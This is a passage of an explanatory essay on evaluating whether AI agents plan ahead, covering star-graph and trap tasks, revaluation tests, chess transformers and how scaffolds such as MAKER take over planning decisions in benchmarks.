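A serialisation is a rule that picks out, from any state, which later states count as the next subgoal, and never leads in a circle. Its width is the largest width of any of the pieces it creates. Bonet and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that carries packages across a grid to a target square, one at a time:

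| Subgoals given to the search | Width with any number of packages |
|---|---|
| None | Unlimited |
| Deliver one more package | 2 |
| Pick up a package, then deliver it | 1 |
| Move one square closer to the package or target, pick up, drop off | 0 |

At width 0, every subgoal is one action away, so the serialisation is a rule for choosing the next action. Bonet and Geffner prove this in general. The delivery task therefore needs no lookahead if the agent has the right rule, a small search if it has only the right subgoals, and a potentially enormous search if it has neither.

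The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, also has width 0. A known rule solves it by alternating between moving the smallest disc, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. The agent only has to remember which kind of move comes next and the direction, which depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. With 20 discs the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An evaluator could learn about an agent's execution from a failure at move 600,000, but not about its lookahead.

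Serialisations can also prevent irreversible mistakes. In Childsnack, an agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it gives gluten-free sandwiches to children who don't need them, it may run out and be unable to finish the task. Drexler and colleagues show that serving the allergic children first reduces the task to pieces of width 1. In Driverlog, delivering the packages before parking the trucks avoids moving a truck out of its final position.

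Floortile is a less clear-cut case. Robots paint a grid of tiles and can't drive over wet ones, so they can trap themselves. Drexler and colleagues reduce the width to 2 with a single instruction to paint another tile while keeping every remaining tile reachable in a suitable order. Checking that condition takes little computation, but supplying it means the agent doesn't have to look ahead itself.

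An evaluator who finds a good order proves that the task is decomposable, but not that the agent already had that order. For example, an agent that worked out for itself that the allergic children should eat first has considered the later consequences of its choices. Nobody will calculate widths for an office or coding benchmark, but the evaluator can split the task into its obvious parts and give each to a fresh copy of the agent in the order listed. If the combined results pass about as often as ordinary runs, the task doesn't require the agent to coordinate the parts.

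### What scores on planning-competition tasks show

These tools help interpret the best recent result on language models and classical planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight of the competition domains that Chen, Zenn and colleagues used. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and a separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's strongest model, solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

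The researchers also replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it stops a language model from relying on what words like "truck" mean. Gemini still solved 231. GPT-5 was more affected, dropping from 205 to 152.

The results by domain are easier to interpret next to those of the fixed programs:

| Domain | Fixed program (of 90) | Scorpion Maidu (of 45) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (of 45) | Gemini, random names (of 45) |
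|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 90 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic | 90 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Transport | 90 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Rovers | 12 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 0 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 22 | 15 | 14 |

In Spanner, an agent walks along a corridor collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate. It can't walk back, and each spanner works only once, so leaving one behind can make the task unsolvable. Picking up every spanner it passes always works. Gemini's perfect score shows that it can find or remember a rule like this and apply it reliably, but not that it can look further ahead as the task grows, because the same rule works for five spanners and for 400.

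Blocksworld is similar. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often unstacked all the blocks and rebuilt from scratch. This strategy needs no lookahead, so many of Gemini's 11 failures, on tasks with as many as 477 blocks, were probably mistakes in execution. Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors, also has a rule that solves every task, so Gemini's nine failures there are weak evidence about its ability to plan.

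Sokoban is better evidence of planning than Spanner. The agent pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can trap a box for good. The game is intractable in general, and has no known shortcut that works for all of it. The fixed program solved none of the 45 tasks, and Gemini solved 15. Those 15 successes are harder to explain without lookahead than Gemini's 45 successes in Spanner. Its failures in Sokoban are ambiguous, however, because some of the puzzles are also very long.

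In the four domains where a fixed program solves every task, Gemini solved 145 tasks and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 137. In the other four, Gemini solved 100 and Scorpion Maidu solved 97, but 44 of Gemini's 100 came from Childsnack, where serving the allergic children first makes the task much easier. In the remaining three, Rovers, Floortile and Sokoban, Gemini solved 56 of 135 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 74. Gemini's overall lead therefore depends on domains with simple strategies.

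Corrêa and colleagues argue that the models are really planning, and they have a good case. They define planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into a goal state. Gemini did that on new tasks, and some of its valid plans were hundreds of steps long. Recall of familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain the results. With random names, Gemini consistently recognised four of the domains from their structure, but never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It lost only seven tasks in each group of four.

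In Spanner, Gemini had to infer from meaningless symbols that it should collect everything before reaching the gate. This may well have involved considering later consequences, which counts as planning even in the narrower sense. Gemini may also have learned the strategy in training, even if it never named the domain. Either way, discovering the rule takes much less lookahead than the length of the plan might suggest. The study is strong evidence that a language model can produce long, valid plans, but weaker evidence about how far ahead it looks.

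### Comparing agents that plan first with agents that go step by step

Many agent benchmarks have no formal rules, and a good greedy baseline may be impossible to write. An evaluator can then compare two versions of the same agent, one that writes a full plan before acting and one that chooses a single action at a time. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with four models on questions that require several database lookups or searches, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees.

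The full-plan agent wrote out all its tool calls in advance and made a new plan only if a call failed. The step-by-step agent saw the result of each call before choosing the next. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The full-plan agent usually used a third to a half as many input tokens, since it didn't have to reread its instructions at every step.

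The largest gaps were for Gemini 3 Flash, which did 15 and 17 points worse on two datasets when it worked step by step. This looks like a failure of execution, because on those datasets the step-by-step agent repeated an identical tool call in 29% and 36% of tasks, compared with 2% or less for the full-plan agent. But the open model Qwen3-235B did ten points better step by step on questions that require searching Wikipedia.

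The researchers also checked whether deeper questions favoured either approach, and in most cases they didn't. They define depth as the length of the longest chain of tool calls in which each call needs the result of the one before. This is closer to task length than to lookahead depth. Finding Instagram's parent company and then looking up that company's employees takes two dependent calls, but there is no first call that looks good and then prevents the second from working. A failed call also didn't end the task, because the agents could retry up to eight times.

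Equal accuracy suggests these tasks don't reward committing to a plan in advance. It doesn't prove they can be solved greedily, because the step-by-step agent could think about later steps before each call and may have replanned every time. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions over stable data, and expect step-by-step work to have an advantage when the agent has to explore. Evaluators can use the comparison as a warning sign when they have no better baseline. If writing a full plan makes no difference, a high score on those tasks is poor evidence that the agent needed one.

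## Building tasks that require looking ahead

If the baselines pass most of a benchmark, the evaluator may have to write new tasks. In a good test of lookahead, the right first move depends on facts several steps ahead, and nothing visible at the first move reveals it. A wrong move is hard or impossible to undo. The evaluator can also change how far ahead the agent has to look without changing the number of steps.

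The late-flight trip to Lisbon is weak in one of these respects, because if every trip in a benchmark has a late flight, an agent can pass them all by never buying the cheapest ticket. The evaluator should add an equal number of trips in which the cheapest ticket is the right one. In these, the last train could run later and the hotel could cost €130. The trip would then cost €225 with the €90 flight and €265 with the €130 flight, which is over the €250 budget. If both kinds of trip have the same fares and landing times, any fixed rule about tickets will be right only half the time, so the agent has to check the later steps to do better.

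### Constructing a star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star graph as a minimal task that requires lookahead. The graph has a central node and k branches of m nodes each, for a total of km + 1 nodes and km connections. The agent has to find the branch that ends at a given target.

In a graph with three branches of three nodes each, the centre might be node 7 and the branches 2–9–4, 5–1–8 and 3–6–0. The agent sees only the target, 8, and nine pairs of connected nodes in random order (6–0, 5–1, 7–3, 9–4, 7–2, 1–8, 3–6, 2–9, 7–5). Nodes 2, 3 and 5 look the same from the centre because each has one connection leading outward. An agent that picks one of them at random is right a third of the time, or 1/k of the time with k branches. To do better, it can trace the path back from 8 to 1 to 5, which connects to the centre, so 5 is the correct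 first step.

Only this first move tests lookahead. From node 5 there is only one way onward, so the agent can follow the connections without knowing the target. Suppose a graph has five branches of ten nodes, and an agent guesses the first node and looks up the rest. It gets the whole path right 20% of the time. But if the evaluator marks each node separately and supplies the correct earlier nodes, the agent scores 92% on average, because it always gets the last nine right. Xu and colleagues avoid this inflated score by asking only for the first node.

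The same shortcut can spoil training. In standard training, a language model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one, so it can learn to look up single connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that once a model learns this shortcut, only the first node of the answer still teaches it to search. If a model trained on whole paths fails, it may have had too little to learn search from, so its failure is weak evidence that its architecture can't look ahead.

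Very short branches allow another shortcut. With m = 1, the target is the answer. With m = 2, the answer is the node paired with the target, so a model can find that pair and copy the other node. In the example above, where m = 3, copying gives 1, which is wrong. The model has to use the result of one lookup to make a second, and each extra node per branch adds another lookup. Using only two branches also makes the task a little easier, because the model can follow one to its end and choose the other if the target isn't there.

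Accuracies aren't directly comparable when the number of branches differs. Xu and colleagues correct for guessing with

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They also require results that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. On 100 graphs with five branches, an agent that guesses gets about 20 right on average, and it would need roughly 40 to meet this standard. A test of that size could miss a weak ability to look ahead.

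Longer branches also mean a longer list of connections, so the evaluator should keep the number of connections fixed. With 24 connections, the graph can have eight branches of three nodes, six of four, four of six or three of eight. To vary task length instead, the evaluator can give the agent several graphs in a row, each with its own target.

If the agent moves through the graph one node at a time, it must not be able to find the right branch by trial and error. In a graph with five branches of four nodes, trying every branch takes at most 36 moves, because each of the four wrong branches takes eight moves there and back and the right one takes four. Either one-way connections or a limit of four moves prevents this.

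A star graph tests a narrow kind of planning, because an agent that traces back from the target never meets a fork and so doesn't have to compare alternatives. To choose between two itineraries, an agent has to work out what follows from each. The evaluator can make the task more like that choice by attaching a few dead-end chains to the outer end of every branch. The target then has several connections, only one of which leads back to the centre.

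### Traps for greedy agents

A greedy agent has to guess in a star graph, but in a trap the wrong move looks better to it. Wang and colleagues base their proofs on a simple trap in which an agent chooses between actions A and B, and its scoring rule ranks A higher. Neither action gives an immediate reward. Each leads to a state with only one further action, which gives no reward after A and a reward of M after B. A greedy agent takes A and gets no reward, and the designer can make M as large as they like.

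Beam search, which keeps several partial plans and drops the lowest-scoring ones, can fail in the same way. If it keeps eight plans, a designer can make it fail with nine bad first actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The search drops the good action before reaching the reward. An agent that looks one step beyond its first action finds M and chooses correctly.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove the problem, because the designer can move the reward further away. Suppose an agent adds up the rewards from its next k actions and ignores everything later. If each important reward comes from action k + 1, the agent can't tell the good choice from the bad one. In a task of H steps, Wang and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be at least

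R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the half-brackets mean rounding down. An agent that counts two actions ahead in a 13-step task can miss four such rewards. Evaluators can use this construction to measure lookahead. They can start with a consequence one step after the choice and move it one step later at a time. The point at which success drops suggests how far ahead the agent looks.

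Wang and colleagues also looked for traps in their question-answering tasks, where the agent moves through a knowledge graph, or network of linked facts. Each question came with a portion of the graph that contained at least one correct path. They counted a first action as a trap if it had one of the best immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than an available alternative did, such as a part of the graph from which the agent couldn't reach the answer.

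Averaged over three datasets, the greedy strategy chose a trap first 56% of the time and recovered from only 5% of its first errors. With a two-step lookahead, the agent chose a trap 24% of the time and recovered from 22% of its errors. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several possible futures before each move and replans after it. It chose a trap 18% of the time and recovered from 30% of its errors.

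In the experiment most useful to evaluators, Wang and colleagues forced the first action. When that action was correct, the gap between greedy and lookahead strategies closed, which suggests that the gap came from the first decision. If it had come from mistakes in later steps, it should have remained. Evaluators can run the same test on any two agents that differ in success rate. The result needs replication, though, because Wang and colleagues give no success rates for it. Their beam search results also complicate the explanation. Beam search chose traps 72% of the time, more often than the greedy strategy, yet it answered more questions correctly on all three datasets, so some traps must have done less damage than others.

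### Whether step-by-step reasoning is greedy

Wang and colleagues' proofs don't establish their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is itself a greedy policy and so can't amount to planning. In the proofs, the agent has a fixed score for each action, and the designer builds an environment in which the preferred action is wrong. But a language model can change its preference after reading a description of the environment. Given the simple trap above, it could look one step ahead by writing that A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of M, and then choose B.

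The knowledge-graph experiments don't settle the question either. Their greedy strategy picks the available action with the most immediate appeal. This shows what happens when an agent ignores later consequences, but a model writing freely may well consider them. In the late-flight trip, a model that adds up the cost of both itineraries in its trace has done all the lookahead the task needs. Xu and colleagues taught their models to write much longer searches, working backward for up to twenty steps.

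One of Wang and colleagues' results also counts against the broader claim. They tested agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores in which some plausible actions make the goal unreachable. An agent that alternated between written thoughts and actions succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning, which reasoned in writing before acting, reached 77.4% without external search. The researchers credit this model with partial lookahead. The weaker agent's results suggest that written reasoning is sometimes greedy, but evaluators have to test this for each agent.

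### When learned values replace search

A more serious objection to tests of lookahead is that an agent can pass them by acting greedily on good values, where a value is an estimate of how well things will eventually turn out after an action. A booking agent might have learned from thousands of trips that flights landing late at night tend to cause trouble. It could then avoid the late flight without checking the price of a taxi. Wang and colleagues don't rule this out in their proofs, because they don't assume that the agent's scores contain any information about the future.

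Chess provides the best example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million games and estimated the chance of winning after every legal move using Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest one predicts a value for each legal move from the current position and plays the move with the highest value.

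A transformer trained on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a full sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, solved 95.6% using search. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the transformer's training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues attribute its success to learning values good enough that it can simply pick the highest-valued move. Stockfish had already done the searching needed to produce the training values, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor thread.

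The network might still look ahead, because, as Ruoss and colleagues point out, a transformer could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, one with two layers solved 55% of puzzles, one with four layers solved 41%, and one with 16 layers solved 81%. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further improvement. The extra layers could be helping with search, or they could just improve pattern recognition.

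The model sometimes switched between winning lines of play and failed to finish the game, which suggests it wasn't following a plan. This happened when several moves all led to a certain win, because their values were nearly the same and gave the model no basis for sticking with one line. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. An evaluator could test an agent for similar behaviour by giving it several equally good routes to a goal and checking whether it keeps making progress along one of them.

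### Fresh instances and changed rules

Evaluations usually guard against memorisation by using new instances, but a model can still rely on learned values in them. Nearly every chess game reaches positions the model has never seen, and its values still work there because a queen or an exposed king matters in much the same way from one game to the next.

Star graphs are better protected because Xu and colleagues give the nodes new random labels in every graph. A model can't learn a node's value in advance and has to work it out from the list of connections. The random names that Corrêa and colleagues used in planning-competition tasks offer less protection because the rules of each domain stay the same.

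When the pieces of a task have fixed meanings, the evaluator can change the starting position, the rules or the goal. Values the agent learned earlier may then be wrong, while a search that uses the new rules will still work. In Chess960, for example, the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' main models had a rating of 2054 in standard chess but 1539 in Chess960.

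In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model to copy Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The model also played people and other programs on the website Lichess. The third game they used, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

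| Game | Legal moves in tournaments | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

The model could still move the pieces legally in Chess960, so its fall from third to fifth place can't have come mainly from illegal moves. Whenever the rules change, an evaluator should similarly check that the agent can still choose valid actions. If it can't, its failures are weak evidence about lookahead.

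On Lichess, however, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so they play Chess960 worse too. The weakened versions of Stockfish search for a good move in either game, and the model was weaker against them in Chess960 than in standard chess. It is therefore safer to measure an agent against a search program or known correct answers than against people who face the same unfamiliar conditions.

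Horde is harder to interpret because it changes both the goal and the pieces. The model won 76 of 250 games as Black, which has normal pieces and a new goal, and 31 as White, which has only pawns and the usual goal. Black has a slight advantage in Horde, but probably not enough to explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would change only the goal or only the pieces.

### Revaluation tests

Psychologists and neuroscientists use revaluation tests to check more precisely whether a choice comes from stored values. The experimenter changes something late in a sequence and then checks whether the learner changes its first choice. This helps distinguish model-free learners, which store how much reward each action has brought, from model-based learners, which store what each action leads to and calculate its value when they need it.

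Suppose an agent learns two routes. A1 leads to A2 and then to A3, which pays €10. B1 leads to B2 and then to B3, which pays €1. The evaluator then makes one of two changes and shows the agent only the later parts of the routes, starting from A2 and B2. In reward revaluation, the payments swap, so A3 pays €1 and B3 pays €10. In transition revaluation, the payments stay the same, but A2 now leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. Finally, the agent chooses between A1 and B1. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment of this kind, in which people learned sequences of three stimuli.

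B1 is now the right choice in both versions. A model-free learner still prefers A1, because it hasn't visited either starting point since the change, so its stored values are out of date. A model-based learner follows each route forward using what it has just learned, and chooses B1.

Passing the reward version doesn't prove that an agent searches, however. It could instead use a successor representation, a stored record of how much time it expects to spend in each later state. It can then calculate the value of a starting point s as

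V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected time in state s′ and R(s′) is the current reward there. As *Reward Bases* explains, an agent that has stored M can recalculate every value as soon as the rewards change. It doesn't have to follow the routes again. But after the transitions change, M still says that A1 leads to A3, so the agent wrongly chooses A1. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this idea to explain how a simple learning rule could produce choices that look model-based.

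A third version, policy revaluation, changes a reward in a way that should alter a later choice. The two routes are as the agent first learned them, but B2 has a second exit, which the agent has learned to ignore because it pays nothing. If the agent then starts from B2 and finds that this exit now pays €20, it should switch to B1 and take that exit. An agent using a successor representation built on its old habits stays with A1, because the representation still predicts the usual exit to B3. The three kinds of learner should therefore behave as follows.

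| What the agent has stored | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each first action | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Which states usually follow | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| What each action leads to | Passes | Passes | Passes |

People don't fit any one row exactly. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), participants adapted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but did significantly better when rewards changed. They did about as well after policy revaluation as after transition revaluation. This suggests that people combine model-based learning with something like a successor representation, and an AI agent could combine them too.

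The two-step task, described in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, is another well-known test, but it is easier to misread. A person first chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a particular coloured screen but sometimes to the other one. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time. If the first choice leads to the less likely screen and the person wins, a model-free learner tends to repeat that first choice, while a model-based learner tends to switch to the option that usually leads to the winning screen. But in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions, including after apparently harmless changes to the task. An evaluator who adapts such a test should first run it on simple learners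 whose methods are known.

To use revaluation with a language-model agent, the evaluator could have it book trips between invented cities until it reliably picks the right airline. The agent would then see a new timetable for the last leg only and book another trip from the beginning. Half of the new timetables should make the other airline the right choice, and half should not. An agent that sticks to its habit will be right half the time, and so will one that switches whenever it notices a change.

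Even this can't rule out a value function that takes the new timetable into account. A network trained on enough different timetables might immediately produce good values for a new one. But if it does so for any timetable the evaluator invents, including ones unlike any in its training, it must somehow be working out where each flight leads, and there is then little practical difference between good values and lookahead.

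## Finding and removing the decisions the scaffold makes

A well-built trap shows that some part of the system looked ahead, but not which part. An agent can pass every late-flight trip because its scaffold adds up the cost of each itinerary before the model receives any of them. To credit the model with planning, the evaluator has to list the decisions in a run, find out which component makes each one, and have the model make the planning decisions.

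### Making the inventory

There are several published lists of what a scaffold does. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide its work into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. *MedicalHarness* (2026) needs only three procedures, which build the model's context, execute its actions and determine when to stop. These lists describe software components. For a planning evaluation it is more useful to list decisions, as in this example for a Lisbon booking agent:

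| Decision | The scaffold makes it if... | The model makes it if... |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the job | code asks for a flight, then a transfer, then a hotel | it receives the whole trip and chooses its own steps |
| Ordering and choosing | code totals every itinerary and ranks them | it picks which prices to look up and compares them |
| Retrying | code repeats a failed request | it sees the error and responds |
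| Checking | code rejects bookings that break a rule | it checks its own bookings |
| Remembering | code adds past prices and spending to each prompt | it keeps its own notes |
| Stopping | code ends the run after the hotel booking | it declares the job finished |

The first two rows are mostly planning and the others mostly execution, but the labels can mislead. If the scaffold's check rejects a hotel that costs more than the money left, it catches a mistake after the fact. But if it rejects a flight because the remaining money wouldn't cover a transfer and a hotel, it has done all the lookahead the trip requires. A scaffold that silently cancels and refunds bad tickets also removes the trap.

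The prompt belongs in the inventory too. If it tells the model to compare total trip costs before buying anything, the model does the comparison, but a developer decided it was necessary. That developer may be another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, and the best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912. The paper attributes the gain to the stronger model doing the structural reasoning once, when it builds the scaffold, and leaving the weaker model to handle the remaining cases.

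### What ComtradeBench measured after its repair

Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, write their condition for crediting a score to the model as

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

where D_claimed is the set of decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure and D_model is the set the scaffold leaves to the model. If the condition fails, the evaluator can either return the missing decisions to the model or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

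In Zhang and colleagues' original setup, the condition failed almost completely, which is why a script with no language model nearly matched two frontier models. They then defined three levels of scaffolding. At the first level, the original setup, the scaffold does nearly everything. At the middle level, the scaffold handles the pages and the final file, and the model chooses only whether to retry or skip a page that fails. At the barest level, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records.

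They also replaced the scorer. The original gave 0.987 to a correct set of records and 0.987 to an invented one. The new scorer compares each submission with the true records and penalises both missing and wrong entries. To see whether either repair was enough alone, they ran seven models on a task with duplicate records and scored every run both ways:

| | Original scorer | Scorer that checks the records |
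|---|---|---|
| Scaffold makes the decisions | All seven models: 0.987 | All seven models: 1.000 |
| Model makes the decisions | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the full scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so even a better scorer could not have distinguished them. Their submissions differed with the bare scaffold, but the original scorer graded them badly. It gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, and GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect ones.

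With both repairs in place, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks. Average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes terrible decisions. At the middle level, Llama had retrieved about 83% of the records, and at the barest level it fetched rows but then submitted an empty file. No model scored above 0.127 on another task, which the researchers excluded from the averages. That task required a model to write out 750 records, more than its output limit allowed.

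The middle level avoids this problem, but in 120 runs no model ever chose to skip a page, so the one decision left to the models couldn't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues therefore add that models must vary in what they choose and that the choice must affect the result. Before an experiment, an evaluator can replace the model with fixed rules, such as "always retry" and "always skip". If the rules all score the same, the decision isn't worth measuring.

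Even a mid-range score can come from a single habit. GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 runs. It always began by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the data service's error message marked the request as worth retrying. GPT-4o eventually tried another page number in the 14 successful runs but kept sending the same request in the other 16.

### Adding planning decisions

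All these decisions concern execution. An agent on ComtradeBench should always fetch every page, clean the records and submit them, so it never has to choose between courses of action by comparing where they would lead. The repaired benchmark can therefore reveal large differences between models without providing any evidence about planning.

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) study scaffolds that take over the planning instead. In one experiment, a small model suggests moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on a five-by-five grid. The scaffold keeps a list of positions it could explore and picks the one with the lowest total of moves so far plus the box's distance from its target. At each position it considers only the model's two preferred moves. The model helps judge which moves are promising, but the scaffold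 stores the alternatives and chooses between them.

A star graph with centre 7, target 8 and branches 2–9–4, 5–1–8 and 3–6–0 shows the division more clearly. A scaffold asks the model which nodes connect to 8, and the model answers 1. Asked about 1, the model answers 5 and 8, and the scaffold ignores 8 because it has already visited it. Asked about 5, the model answers 1 and 7. The scaffold has now reached the centre, so it returns 5 as the first step. The same scaffold would work on branches a thousand nodes long. The system passes a test of lookahead, although the model only looked up direct connections.

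For a claim about planning, D_claimed therefore has to include which options to consider, what would follow from each, which one to take, and when to change course. The evaluator can, and usually should, leave retrying failed requests and formatting a submission to the scaffold, because otherwise a model that plans well may score zero for the same reason Llama did.

### A million steps with the strategy supplied

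The most extreme case of a scaffold making the decisions is MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't produce a long reasoning trace before answering.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the positions of the discs, the previous move and the standard rule of alternating between moving the smallest disc and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The previous move showed which kind of move came next, so the model didn't have to track this itself. The model returned the next move and the new positions, and the scaffold passed these to the next call.

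Meyerson and colleagues had thus settled the strategy, the decomposition and the number of steps before the run began. The scaffold also checked the answers. It sampled the same move several times until one answer led every other by three votes, and discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words).

Voting explains most of the reliability. If the model is right with probability p, its errors are independent and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then the probability that the right answer wins by k votes is

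1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps. The task length at which the system has an even chance of finishing rises from 693 steps to about 690 million, although the model itself is no better.

Meyerson and colleagues say they designed the experiment to isolate execution from insight. The result is strong evidence that a system can execute a very long task without error, but it is not evidence that the model can plan one. They also let agents choose how to decompose multiplication problems. With enough voting, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. This gives the model one planning decision, although the model could have recalled a well-known decomposition for long multiplication.

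Supplying the strategy doesn't guarantee success, even on much shorter tasks. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a similar scaffold for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. The scaffold again supplied the best strategy and asked for one move per call. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, this approach stopped working beyond 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves.

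The errors clustered on a few hard steps, where the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. By the formula above, if a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer is the first to gain a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model write out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed, which let it solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs. The model used these later moves to catch errors in applying a known strategy. Although they call this lookahead, the model didn't have to choose a strategy by its consequences.

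### What comparisons of whole scaffolds show

Most agents fall between MAKER and a bare model. Researchers usually study them by running the same models in several complete scaffolds, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) does across a range of workflows. This shows how much the choice of scaffold matters, but not which of the scaffold's decisions made the difference.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a preregistered comparison on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered questions from its two easier levels in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second has separate planner, actor and rater roles. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model fills every role, so the last two scaffolds require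 a plan, but the model determines its content.

Changing the scaffold changed accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault at the provider. Counting those runs as failures reduces the largest difference between scaffolds for Opus at that level to 14 points.

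Planning may not explain even the smaller figure, because the ReAct agent had a different web browsing tool and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Starace's statistical model estimates similar benefits from them for Opus. Both also handled errors better than ReAct, so part of the gain may come from better execution. At Level 2, runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with three roles, 51% with plan-then-execute and 38% with ReAct.

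Starace predicted that writing a plan first would help most on questions with attached documents. The results supported this in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that effect disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. But there were only 16 such questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, which left no room for improvement, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on documents with every scaffold. Nobody measured how much lookahead the questions needed, and an agent that opens a spreadsheet and reports a total may not benefit from a plan.

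*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating individual decisions. The study started with a minimal coding scaffold and added one component at a time, testing two models on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
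| Subagents designed for this benchmark | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of earlier history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The component they call explicit planning, a to-do list that the model writes and updates, brought only small gains. The most helpful component was a set of subagents for studying the original program, comparing its behaviour with the new one's, and reviewing the submission. Subagents with generic software-engineering roles, such as architecture design, made the scores worse. The helpful roles already contain a good way to divide up the work, which the researchers chose, so they belong under "splitting up the job" in the inventory, whatever the component is called. The small gains from the to-do list therefore don't mean that planning matters little on ProgramBench.

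### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

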